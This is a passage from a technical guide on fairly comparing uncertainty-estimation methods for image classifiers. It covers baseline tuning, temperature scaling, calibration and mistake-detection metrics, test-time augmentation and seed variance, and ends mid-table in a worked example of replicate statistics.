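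When only one forward pass per image is allowed, neither deep ensembles nor SWAG can be used. The natural alternatives are methods that measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. Gillis and Trappenberg rate several of these among the best at recognising out-of-distribution images, although they treat deep ensembles as the reference standard for uncertainty overall.

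### Tuning the baselines

A deep ensemble takes nearly all its settings from ordinary training. The other methods add settings of their own, and the cost of searching over them varies a great deal. Jordahn and colleagues did the following for their image classifiers:

| Method | Added settings | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | number of networks | none |
| SWAG | learning rate, recording time, rank, samples | 21 learning rates, each a new recording phase |
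| Monte Carlo dropout | dropout rate, samples | 7 or 8 rates, each a new training run |
| Last-layer Laplace | prior variance, samples | 21 values, no retraining |
| IVON | several optimiser settings | none; published values |

They held out 2,000 images from the CIFAR training set, scored every candidate on them by log-likelihood and kept the best. They tuned SWAG this way separately for each of the 30 trained networks, with learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.1. For the WRN-16-4, this took 630 recording phases and 63,000 epochs on each dataset, compared with 3,000 epochs to train the networks themselves. Few papers would have the compute to tune a SWAG baseline this well.

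Counting its learning-rate search, one SWAG model for the WRN-28-10 took 200 + 21 × 25 = 725 epochs. That is enough to train 3.6 ordinary networks, and the model scored about as well as an ensemble of 3.7 of them. The search for the WRN-16-4 was much longer and gave a much smaller benefit. Searching on one network and reusing the learning rate for the others takes fewer epochs, but risks giving every replicate the same lucky or unlucky choice.

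IVON did badly on the WRN-28-10. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that more tuning would have helped, but each trial would have required training from scratch. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the method.

Borrowing published settings saves computation but can give poor results. The Laplace approximation has a noise scale that sets the width of its Gaussian. Ashukha and colleagues found that the best scale on CIFAR-100 was 0.022 for a WRN-28-10 and 0.478 for a PreResNet-110, more than 20 times as large. They chose these values on held-out images, averaging over five random starts, and then reused them for networks trained on the full training set. In the same study, cyclical SGLD did much better on CIFAR-10 with three epochs of added noise per cycle than with the ten its inventors had used.

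#### An untuned baseline

In *VOLTA*, Ray and Srivastava (2026) compare a new method with ten baselines, including SWAG. They ran SWAG for 20 epochs at a single learning rate of 0.001, with rank 20 and ten samples. Maddox and colleagues used rates 10 to 50 times higher on CIFAR, though with other networks. On CIFAR-100, SWAG had an ECE of 0.093 and the new method 0.017.

Very little of that gap can be credited to the new method with confidence. The new method used temperature scaling, but SWAG did not. It also classified features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, while the baselines trained a small network with four convolutional layers from scratch. The new method reached 66.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the best baseline reached 62.7%, but a single WRN-28-10 trained by Ashukha and colleagues reached 80.7%. The ten baselines did not include a deep ensemble.

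#### The choice of network

The choice of architecture can also bias the comparison. Jordahn and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation to suit the Bayesian methods, and this made the ordinary networks worse. On CIFAR-100, a single ordinary WRN-16-4 had an NLL of 1.022 and an accuracy of 73.6% with the replacement, against 0.949 and 76.0% with batch normalisation. SWAG's NLL of 0.960 is clearly better than the first figure but slightly worse than the second. An ensemble of five ordinary networks had an NLL of 0.799 with the replacement and 0.719 with batch normalisation.

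The researchers reran the ensembles and the last-layer Laplace approximations with batch normalisation and reached the same conclusions about both, but they did not rerun SWAG. A fair design would test all the methods on the same network and also test each one with the layers that suit it best.

#### Tuning the ensemble as a whole

Deep ensembles can gain from tuning too. Practitioners usually pick the weight decay and stopping point that suit a single network and use them for every member. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, instead chose the weight decay, temperature and stopping point by the score of the whole ensemble. This generally matched or beat tuning the members one by one, though the gain varied widely between tasks and metrics.

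Joint tuning needs images that several members have not trained on, but holding out the same images from every member means no member trains on them. Fredsgaard and Schmidt propose holdout sets that overlap only partly, so that the ensemble as a whole trains on more of the data. A new method that narrowly beats an ensemble of individually tuned networks may not beat a jointly tuned ensemble.

### Fitting the temperature

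Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 makes the predictions less confident, and a T below 1 makes them more confident. An ensemble or a SWAG model outputs an average of probabilities, which has no logits, but the logarithms of the averaged probabilities serve just as well:

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

For averaged probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 squares each one and rescales the results to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

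Ashukha and colleagues argue that every method should get this correction before log-likelihoods are compared. A network's temperature after training is partly an arbitrary result of the training schedule, and they found that the ranking of the methods, including which came first, could change with temperature. They therefore based the DEE on the calibrated log-likelihood, which scores each method at its best temperature.

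Fitting T requires labelled images that the networks have not trained on, and CIFAR has no official validation set. Holding some images out of training gives weaker networks, which are not comparable with published ones trained on all 50,000 images. Splitting the test set avoids that problem but adds noise. Ashukha and colleagues reduced the noise with what they call test-time cross-validation:

1. Split the test images at random into two halves.
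2. Fit the temperature on the first half and compute the score on the second, then swap the halves.
3. Repeat with five random splits and average the scores.

Each image is scored with a temperature fitted to other images. Overfitting is unlikely because the procedure fits only one number to 5,000 images. It does not prevent overfitting through other settings chosen using the test set, such as SWAG's learning rate.

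#### What remains after scaling

Much of the advantage of Bayesian methods over ordinary networks disappeared once each was evaluated at its best temperature. On CIFAR-10 with a PreResNet-164 and ten samples, a single ordinary network had a calibrated NLL of 0.144, while variational inference and the Laplace approximation both had 0.146. SWAG was still clearly better than the single network at 0.128, and ten independent networks scored 0.107. Dropout lost most of its lead on the WideResNet. VGG-16 was the exception on CIFAR-10, with some Bayesian methods still ahead of the single network. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling moved deep ensembles into first place for VGG-16 and the WideResNet.

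Relying on calibrated log-likelihood alone has three problems. It gives a method no credit for being well calibrated without correction, which is part of what SWAG offers. It also follows accuracy closely, with a correlation above 0.95 across the methods tested, compared with 0.86 or more before scaling, so it adds less information beyond accuracy than its name suggests. And a temperature fitted on ordinary test images may be wrong for shifted ones, as Maddox and colleagues' results on STL-10 showed. Reporting the NLL both before and after scaling addresses most of these problems, because the difference between the two is the part of the loss that a single fitted temperature can correct.

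#### Average first, then calibrate

An ensemble's temperature should be fitted after its members' predictions are averaged. Averaging lowers confidence and usually raises accuracy, so if every member is already calibrated, the ensemble will be underconfident.

Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, describe the same effect through entropy. Entropy is a concave function, so the entropy of an average prediction is at least the average of the members' entropies. They measured the consequences for ResNets trained on all of CIFAR-100:

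| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Average of those networks | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Average of the calibrated networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Average first, then calibrate | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

Calibrating the members before averaging them raised the ensemble's ECE from 0.059 to 0.132 and its NLL from 0.782 to 0.859. If the ensemble is underconfident in every bin, its average confidence is about 65%, roughly 13 points below its accuracy. The plain average did better because its members were overconfident, and averaging happened to cancel much of their overconfidence. Pooling the predictions and then fitting one temperature gave the lowest NLL, though only 0.012 below the plain average.

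They also tried fitting one shared temperature to all the members so that their averaged prediction scores best. This left each member slightly overconfident and the ensemble nearly calibrated, and it worked about as well as averaging first and then fitting the temperature. Averaging first is simpler because it treats the ensemble like any other classifier.

The effect is larger when the members start out underconfident. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels and tends to lower confidence. With mixup on CIFAR-100, averaging twenty SWAG models raised the ECE from 0.033 to 0.055, and averaging twenty dropout models raised it from 0.049 to 0.091. A SWAG or dropout ensemble therefore needs its own temperature as much as a deep ensemble does.

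Their tests on altered images also favour pooling first. They trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with added Gaussian noise. Single networks had an ECE of 0.066, the plain ensemble 0.151 and the ensemble with a fitted temperature 0.017. With unfamiliar classes from CIFAR-100, the fitted temperature widened the gap in median entropy between familiar and unfamiliar images from 0.359 to 0.521. That result is less convincing, because a lower temperature can spread out the entropy values without ranking the images any better.

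### Choosing the score

#### Expected calibration error

ECE has a bias that depends on the number of bins. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has 1,000 test images in a bin with confidence near 0.8. By chance, the accuracy in that bin will differ from 0.8 by about 0.010 on average. If the same images are split into ten bins of 100, the average difference grows to 0.032. ECE uses the absolute value of each difference, so the classifier gets a positive ECE even though its true calibration error is zero.

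Wide bins can instead hide calibration error. If half the images in a bin have confidence 0.7, the other half 0.9, and both halves are right 80% of the time, the bin shows no error. Separate bins for the two halves would each show an error of 0.1.

The bias also differs between classifiers, which is worse for a comparison. For a bin of 1,000 images at confidence 0.99, the gap between accuracy and confidence expected by chance is only 0.0025, a quarter of the value at 0.8. A classifier that gives more images a confidence near 1 therefore has a smaller bias. Ashukha and colleagues also point out that ECE uses only the most probable class. They tried thresholded adaptive calibration error, which covers all classes, leaves out tiny probabilities below a threshold, and puts the same number of images in every bin. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, the ranking of the methods still changed with the threshold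 and the number of bins.

Newer ECE estimators are less sensitive to the number of bins. In a synthetic test with four classes, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that the ordinary ECE shifted by up to 0.02 as the number of bins went from 5 to 50, while versions with equal-sized bins or a bias correction stayed stable. The test data were extremely miscalibrated (ECE of about 0.43), so the size of the shift may not carry over to CIFAR. Still, many published differences in ECE are smaller than 0.02.

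*V-ECE* (2026) estimates calibration error using a fitted function that corrects the classifier's probabilities. For the absolute-value form of the error, the estimate is unbiased if the function gets the direction of each correction right, even if it gets the size wrong. Mistakes in direction bias the estimate in proportion to how miscalibrated the classifier is at that point, so they have little effect where the classifier is nearly calibrated.

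None of these estimators makes calibration error a proper score, but it is a useful description when reported with the estimator, the number of bins and the signed version. Methods should be ranked by NLL before and after scaling, with the Brier score as a check that a few very bad predictions do not determine the result.

#### AUROC for mistakes

When the AUROC measures how well a classifier flags its own mistakes, it is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. This number can fall when a classifier improves. Suppose two classifiers give the same confidences to six images:

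| Confidence | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | right |
| 0.90 | right | right |
| 0.85 | wrong | wrong |
| 0.80 | right | right |
| 0.50 | wrong | right |
| 0.40 | wrong | right |

Classifier A has three right and three wrong answers. In eight of the nine pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right one has the higher confidence, so A's AUROC is 0.89. Classifier B corrects two of A's mistakes, but its AUROC is 0.40 because its only remaining mistake is a confident one. Each AUROC is measured on that classifier's own mistakes, and B's mistake is harder to detect.

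Ashukha and colleagues recommend the accuracy-rejection curve instead. It shows a classifier's accuracy on the remaining images as more of the least confident ones are rejected. In the example, both classifiers are right on three of the four most confident images. With all six images kept, B is right on five and A on three, and B's accuracy is never below A's at any cut-off. The area under the curve, averaged over the six possible cut-offs, is 0.84 for B and 0.75 for A.

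The curve compares classifiers at the same share of rejected images, which is better than comparing them at the same confidence threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, an underconfident classifier might keep only a few very easy images and so appear highly accurate. AUROC remains valid for out-of-distribution detection, because which images are out of distribution does not depend on the classifier.

### Test-time augmentation

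Many comparisons omit test-time augmentation, a baseline that averages a network's predictions over several randomly cropped or mirrored versions of the same image. It needs no extra training or storage, and most networks have already trained on images altered in this way.

Ashukha and colleagues tested it on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. For the ensembles, each network saw a different random crop, so the number of passes stayed the same. These are the calibrated NLLs:

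| Passes | Deep ensemble | Deep ensemble with random crops | One network with random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.823 | 0.855 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.805 | 0.793 | 0.851 |
| 50 | 0.788 | 0.739 | 0.805 |

Without augmentation, the single network scored 0.938. With 50 random crops, it scored 0.805, the same as ten independent networks. It needed a tenth of the training and storage but five times as many forward passes. The crops also reduced its error rate from 23.9% to 21.1%.

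Random crops made the ensemble of five worse, probably because ImageNet crops can cut away most of an image and five views are too few to make up for it. Augmentation raised the accuracy of the larger ensembles but worsened their log-likelihood at T = 1. Their log-likelihood improved only after temperature scaling, so a comparison without scaling would have made a helpful method look harmful. Milder crops avoided the miscalibration, although stronger ones can give better results after scaling.

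Augmentation also removed the remaining advantage of some Bayesian methods. With 50 random crops on ImageNet, variational inference scored 0.805 and the Laplace approximation 0.809, no better than the ordinary network with the same crops. A new method that averages 50 passes through one network should therefore have to beat an ordinary network averaged over 50 augmented passes.

CIFAR images are small and leave less room for different crops, so augmentation improved the strong methods less there. On CIFAR-100 with a PreResNet-110 and 100 passes, augmentation lowered the calibrated NLL of the single network from 0.848 to 0.775, that of SWAG from 0.701 to 0.683 and that of the deep ensemble from 0.594 to 0.591. SWAG still had a lower NLL than the augmented single network, as did variational inference on the WRN-28-10 (0.679 against 0.738).

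## How much the seed alone changes the results

Seed noise can be as large as the gap between two published methods. Its size depends on which random choices change between the runs:

- the initial weights
- the order of the training images
- data augmentation
- the hardware and software, through rounding
- the split of the data into training, validation and test images
- the hyperparameter search, which may settle on different values each time
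- the finite test set, which is only a sample of the images a classifier could face
- for SWAG, the draw of weight samples

A study that "varies the seed" usually changes the first three, and sometimes fewer. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) trains a model that answers questions about images. Its code passed the seed to the initial weights and dropout but not to the shuffling, so all three runs saw the data in the same order. The paper discloses this, calls its standard deviations a lower bound and gives a one-line fix.

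### The size of each source

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured each source of variance separately on five tasks, including CIFAR-10 with an 11-layer VGG network. They ran 200 seeds for each source while holding the other sources fixed. To vary the data, they pooled all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and drew new training, validation and test sets for each run.

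Resampling the data caused the most variation. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance, about the same amount as changing the order of the images. These contributions overlap, so they do not add up to the total.

With everything else fixed, running each of three search methods 20 times independently, for up to 200 trials per hyperparameter search, produced on average as much variance as changing the initial weights. The spread stopped shrinking before 50 trials, so a longer search over the same ranges would probably not have reduced it.

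When runs share one hyperparameter search, they also share the effect of chance in that search, and averaging more runs does not remove it. Bouthillier and colleagues compared repetitions that reuse one search, which take less compute, with full repetitions, each of which had its own search and data split. A hundred runs that differed only in their initial weights estimated a method's expected score no better than two full repetitions, even on the most favourable task. A hundred runs that varied everything except the search did as well as between two and 100 full repetitions, depending on the task.

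They did not measure the effect of hardware, but they saw results change with the GPU model, the driver and the PyTorch version. Their convolutional networks were not reproducible until they switched on deterministic operations, and they never made their image segmentation task fully reproducible.

### One changed weight is enough

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 thousands of times, with separate seeds for the initial weights, image order and augmentation. After four epochs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points when all three seeds varied and 0.38 when only the seed for the initial weights did. After 64 epochs, the standard deviations were 0.160 and 0.158. In these full-length runs, varying any one seed produced about as much variation as varying all three.

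Jordan trained pairs of networks with identical seeds but multiplied a single weight in one of them by 1.001 at the start of training. After 128 epochs, the two networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, against 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Changing the numerical precision of the first training step had a similar effect. Running the same seed on a different GPU can therefore probably change the result as much as a new seed would.

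This also weakens the warning against starting all members of a deep ensemble from the same weights. Sharing initial weights should reduce diversity only slightly if the members train differently from the first step, at a high learning rate and for long enough. Fort and colleagues found less disagreement when members shared initial weights, but Jordan notes that they used a learning rate below the best one. Branching the members off a partly trained network is still a mistake, because changes made later in training had less effect.

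### Lucky and unlucky seeds

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) used about 1,000 GPU hours to measure how much results differ between the best and worst seeds. On CIFAR-10, he trained a nine-layer ResNet with 10,000 seeds for 30 seconds each, and with 500 seeds for a minute each. On ImageNet, he started from three pretrained networks and used 50 seeds for each.

| Setting | Runs | Mean accuracy ± standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
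|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 90.02 ± 0.23 | 89.01 | 90.83 |
| CIFAR-10, longer training | 500 | 90.70 ± 0.20 | 90.14 | 91.41 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.48 ± 0.10 | 75.25 | 75.69 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, pretrained without labels | 50 | 75.15 ± 0.08 | 74.98 | 75.35 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer, pretrained without labels | 50 | 76.83 ± 0.11 | 76.63 | 77.09 |

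The ImageNet ranges are just under half a point. Picard points out that computer vision researchers widely treat a gain of that size as significant.

The range between the best and worst seeds is a poor way to compare studies because it grows with the number of runs. For a normal distribution, the expected range is 4.5 standard deviations for 50 draws, 6.1 for 500 and 7.7 for 10,000. Picard's corresponding ranges were 4.2 to 4.6, 6.4 and 7.9 standard deviations, so the seeds he calls "black swans" are about as extreme as a normal distribution would produce.

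His concern about unintended selection is stronger. Researchers adjust a method many times before publishing it, and even an adjustment that makes no real difference gives them another random draw. The best of 20 such draws is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, which would be 0.43 points in his short CIFAR-10 setting.

Picard suspected that his ImageNet runs understated the variation between seeds, because they shared pretrained weights and differed only in the last layer's starting weights and the order of the images. Jordan later trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet from scratch and found a standard deviation of 0.118 points, hardly larger than Picard's.

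### Why a lucky seed does not stay lucky

Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan tested this by splitting the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 images and scoring 60,000 fully trained networks on both. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the single best network on the first half was not above average on the second. Retraining to find a lucky seed therefore raises the test score without giving a network that does better on new images.

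This is because fully trained networks make nearly independent errors on different images. For example, 36.2% of the 60,000 networks classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did.

This is enough to predict the spread. Let pᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i. In any one run, the error on that image is either 0 or 1, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The test error is the sum of these errors divided by the number of images N. Variances of independent quantities add, and dividing by N divides the variance by N², so

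variance of the test error = (1/N²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

For Jordan's networks, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The measured value was 0.149.

#### The binomial error

Many people estimate the noise with the binomial formula instead, which gives every image the same chance p of an error:

variance = p(1 − p)/N

At 95% accuracy on 10,000 images, the binomial formula gives a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or 0.22 points. This overstates seed noise because images are not equally hard. Suppose that every run gets 8,800 images right and 200 wrong, and that the other 1,000 each go wrong independently in 30% of runs. The average error is still 5%, but only the 1,000 uncertain images contribute to the variance. Their variances add up to 1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 210, so the standard deviation is √210 = 14.5 images, or 0.145 points. For Jordan's networks, the binomial formula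 overstated the variance by a factor of about 2.5.

Bouthillier and colleagues, however, found that the binomial formula matched their measurements well. They drew new test images for every run, so their results also varied with how hard those images were. The binomial error describes how well a test set represents all possible images, while the independent-errors formula describes how a score changes when the test images stay the same, as in CIFAR comparisons.

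#### A rule of thumb

The independent-errors formula needs many runs to estimate each pᵢ, but Jordan also derived a version for two-class problems that needs only the average error. Let q be the share of runs that label an image positive. The derivation assumes that among images with the same q, a share q really are positive. The average chance of an error on such images is then 2q(1 − q), while the variance of the error is q(1 − q), exactly half. Summing over the test set gives

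variance of the test error ≈ (average error) / 2N

Jordan tested this formula on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes, and it predicted the measured spread almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). With more classes it overestimates the spread, though by less than the binomial formula does. It predicts 0.167 percentage points for the ten-class networks and 0.170 for ImageNet, while the measured values were 0.149 and 0.118.

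### When seeds do make a real difference

If the measured variance is larger than the independent-errors formula predicts, the excess comes from real differences in quality between networks. For Jordan's full-length CIFAR-10 runs, the excess corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.033 points, and for ImageNet, 0.034. Networks trained for just four epochs had a standard deviation of 0.56 points where the formula predicts 0.22, so most of their variance came from differences in quality. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the variance due to differences in quality grew fivefold.

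Real differences are also larger on shifted images, which matters for methods that claim better robustness. Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on four other test sets and estimated the standard deviation that would remain with unlimited test images:

| Test images | Real standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
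| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, with many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

A larger test set would not remove this variation. Only more training runs can average it out.

*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) found a spread of similar size on ImageNet-R, where it tested three versions of a recognition system with three seeds each. Their mean accuracies ranged from 85.13% to 85.27%, with standard deviations of 0.12, 0.37 and 0.38 points, so the differences between the versions are well within the noise. The largest standard deviation is about three times the smallest, but estimates from three runs can easily differ that much by chance.

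#### Certified robustness

Accuracy can be stable across seeds while another property of the same networks varies greatly. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured certified robustness, the share of test images for which a program can prove that changing each pixel by up to a given amount never changes the network's answer. They trained ten small ResNets on MNIST and ten on images of the surface of Mars, with or without frost, and ran the proofs on 100 images per network.

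On MNIST, the standard deviation of accuracy across networks was 0.057 points. At the most sensitive size of pixel change, mean certified robustness was 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The binomial error for 100 images at that mean is only 5.0 points, so the networks really did differ. Networks that were more robust on one half of the images also tended to be more robust on the other, with correlations above 0.96.

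The Mars result is less striking. At five of the six sizes tested, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, which is close to the binomial error, so the small test set could account for much of it. At the sixth size, the standard deviation was 11.8 points.

Le and Cao also list 11 papers on certified robustness that report gains of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. Le and Cao trained their own networks in the ordinary way, and methods designed to raise certified robustness may vary less across seeds, so the comparison is more a reason to repeat those experiments than a refutation of them.

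### The spread of NLL and ECE

The independent-errors argument also applies to NLL, with the variance of −ln p(true class) over runs in place of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). A few images can account for most of the spread. For example, if 30 of 10,000 test images get a true-class probability of 0.9 in half of the runs and 0.001 in the other half, those 30 images alone give the NLL a standard deviation of 0.0019.

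Ashukha and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the NLL after temperature scaling was between 0.002 and 0.005 for single networks on CIFAR-10, between 0.006 and 0.014 for single networks on CIFAR-100, and between 0.001 and 0.003 for ensembles of ten on CIFAR-10. An NLL advantage of 0.004 over such an ensemble is between about one and four standard deviations, depending on the architecture. Temperature scaling removes any variation in overall confidence from seed to seed, so these figures may understate the spread of the unscaled NLL.

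Calibration can depend even more on the seed. *MVC-Bench* (2026) tested models that match medical images with text, using three seeds per model and keeping the data split and settings the same. The standard deviation of the ECE ranged from 0.25 percentage points for the most stable model to 2.49 for the least stable, or 0.0025 to 0.025 on the scale used for ECE elsewhere.

Changing the seed can even reverse the direction of miscalibration. *Deep inference of simulated strong lenses in ground-based surveys* (2025) trained one network design with three seeds to estimate the properties of gravitational lenses from images. One network was slightly overconfident, one almost perfectly calibrated and one slightly underconfident. The task is not classification and the differences were small, but someone who trained only one of the three networks could have reached any of these conclusions about the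 method's calibration.

### The spread of ensembles and SWAG

Averaging predictions should make an ensemble's score steadier than a single network's. Ashukha and colleagues report these standard deviations of the test error on CIFAR-10, in percentage points:

| Network | One network | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 10 | SWAG, 1 sample | SWAG, 5 samples | SWAG, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
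| VGG-16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| PreResNet-110 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| PreResNet-164 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1.17 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

These figures are rough. Ashukha and colleagues list an ordinary WRN-28-10 twice, as an ensemble of one and as a single model, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.15. Both entries describe the same kind of network, so the 0.02 is probably a fluke.

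An ensemble's error varies less between seeds as networks are added, but the reduction is slow. Ensembles of five still varied by about 0.10 points and ensembles of ten by about 0.065, compared with 0.12 for the networks listed as single models. The independent-errors formula suggests why, if pᵢ is taken as the chance that a whole new ensemble misclassifies image i. Averaging pushes most of these chances towards 0 or 1, where they add little or nothing to the variance, so the remaining variation comes from images near the boundary between two classes. The number of such images should fall roughly as 1/√M for M networks. The standard deviation would then fall as the fourth root of M, to 67% of the single-network value at five networks and 56% at ten. The measured reduction at ten was to about 54%. Small ensembles still vary enough to need replicates.

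SWAG has two sources of randomness, the training run and the draw of weights from its Gaussian. With one sample, the draw causes most of the variation. A single draw from the WRN-28-10's Gaussian had an error of 4.98 ± 1.17%, compared with 3.53 ± 0.09% for five draws. The standard deviation fell by a factor of 13, whereas averaging five independent numbers would reduce it only by a factor of √5, or 2.2. A likely reason is that an occasional draw lands where the loss is high, and averaging the probabilities lets the other four draws outweigh it.

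Drawing more samples after the first few does little to reduce the variation in SWAG's score. On CIFAR-100 with PreResNet-110, the standard deviation of the calibrated NLL was 0.033 with one sample, 0.011 with five, 0.010 with ten and 0.008 with 100. Most of the remaining variation comes from the training run, which all the samples share. With 100 samples, SWAG's error on CIFAR-10 varied by 0.10 to 0.14 points, about as much as a single ordinary network's and about twice as much as a ten-network ensemble's.

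SWAG's score varies with both the training run and the samples drawn from the fitted Gaussian, and these need separate checks. Drawing several new sets of samples from one fitted Gaussian shows whether S, the number of samples in each set, is large enough, and requires no retraining. A standard deviation computed only from these draws leaves out the variation between training runs, so it will make SWAG look far more stable than it is.

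## Running five seeds and reading the averages

Scores vary between training runs, so a new method and its baseline each need several replicates. Most papers that repeat their runs use three or five. Five can be enough if the researchers define a replicate before training starts and limit their claims to what five scores can support.

### The procedure

1. Choose the main score, the smallest gap in it that would matter, the number of replicates and the statistical test, all before looking at any test scores.
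2. Tune every method on held-out images, then freeze its settings. If there is enough compute, repeat the search for each replicate, since replicates that share one search also share its luck.
3. For each replicate, draw new initial weights, a new image order, new augmentation and new dropout masks. A replicate of a deep ensemble needs all new members. A replicate of SWAG needs a new training run and new draws from its Gaussian.
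4. Fit the temperature again in each replicate.
5. Score all the replicates with the same code on the same test images.

Everything else stays fixed, including the architecture, the number of epochs, the numbers of ensemble members and SWAG samples, and, as far as possible, the GPU model and library versions.

Five replicates of a five-member ensemble contain 25 networks. Scoring each network separately gives 25 scores for the single-network baseline, and five of the networks can be the starting points for five SWAG replicates.

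Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend varying the data, with a new random split into training and test images for each replicate. Researchers who use CIFAR usually keep the official split so that their scores remain comparable with published ones, and their conclusions apply only to those 10,000 test images. Knopov and Shvai (2026) show in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that for such a claim the spread between runs already includes all the relevant noise, so adding the binomial error of the test set would overstate the uncertainty. On a sentiment task with 872 test sentences, adding it raised the number of runs they needed per method from 5 to 20. A claim about new images from the same source does need to include the uncertainty of the test set, which one can estimate by resampling the test images.

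### Drawing ensembles from a pool

Jordahn and colleagues drew their 30 ensembles of each size from one pool of 30 networks, which reduced training but made the ensembles overlap. Two random ensembles of K networks from a pool of N share K²/N networks on average, which is about 13 for ensembles of 20 from a pool of 30.

Overlapping ensembles score more alike than independent ones. For a score that is a plain average over the members, their standard deviation is √(1 − K/N) times that of independent ensembles. The NLL of an ensemble is not a plain average, so these factors are approximate for a pool of 30:

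| Ensemble size | Networks shared by two ensembles | Spread, relative to independent ensembles | Separate ensembles the pool can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.91 | 6 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.82 | 3 |
| 20 | 13.3 | 0.58 | 1.5 |

The standard error is underestimated by more than the standard deviation. Dividing by √30 treats the 30 ensembles as independent replicates, but the pool holds only enough networks for one and a half separate ensembles of 20. By the same approximation, the resulting standard error is about an eighth of the correct value for ensembles of 20 and about two fifths for ensembles of five.

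On CIFAR-100, Jordahn and colleagues report a standard error of 0.000 for the log-likelihood of a 20-network ensemble, which means it is less than 0.0005. Eight times that is still less than 0.004. The deep ensemble and MultiSWAG differ by 0.017 at that size, so the correction doesn't change their conclusion, though it would matter for a gap of 0.004.

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues trained ten networks and averaged their results over all 252 possible ensembles of five to see whether five members give similar uncertainty estimates to ten. Reusing networks this way suits that purpose. But ten networks make only two ensembles of five with no members in common, so the standard deviation over the 252 is a poor guide to what a newly trained ensemble would do.

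The safe way to use a pool of networks is to divide it into groups that share no networks, so twenty-five networks make five ensembles of five. The groups should be fixed in advance, for example by seed number, so that nobody can try several divisions and keep the one with the best results.

### How little five scores settle

The table shows what a given number of replicates can establish if scores are normally distributed, with all figures in multiples of a standard deviation. The second column gives the 95% range for the true standard deviation as a multiple of the measured one. The third gives half the width of a 95% confidence interval for the mean. The last gives the true gap between two methods that an unpaired t-test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time (80% power).

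| Replicates per method | True standard deviation | Half-width of the interval for the mean | Gap detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 | 2.48 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 1.24 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 0.72 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 0.37 | 0.7 |

If five replicates have a measured standard deviation of 0.0045, the true value could be from 0.0027 to 0.0129. Five replicates are therefore a poor basis for claiming that one method is more stable than another.

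Comparisons with five replicates also miss many real improvements. Suppose two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.003 in NLL and truly differ by 0.004, or 1.3 standard deviations. An unpaired test with five replicates per method detects the difference a little less than half the time, and needs ten to reach 80%.

Improvements that pass the test tend to look too large. With five replicates per method, a gap must be at least 1.46 standard deviations to be significant. If the true gap is half a standard deviation, any significant result in the right direction overstates it about threefold or more.

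### Error bars and their overlap

The following scores are invented to show the arithmetic. They are the NLLs of two methods over five replicates:

| Replicate | Method A | Method B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.612 | 0.607 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.606 | 0.604 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.609 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.615 | 0.611 | 0.004 |
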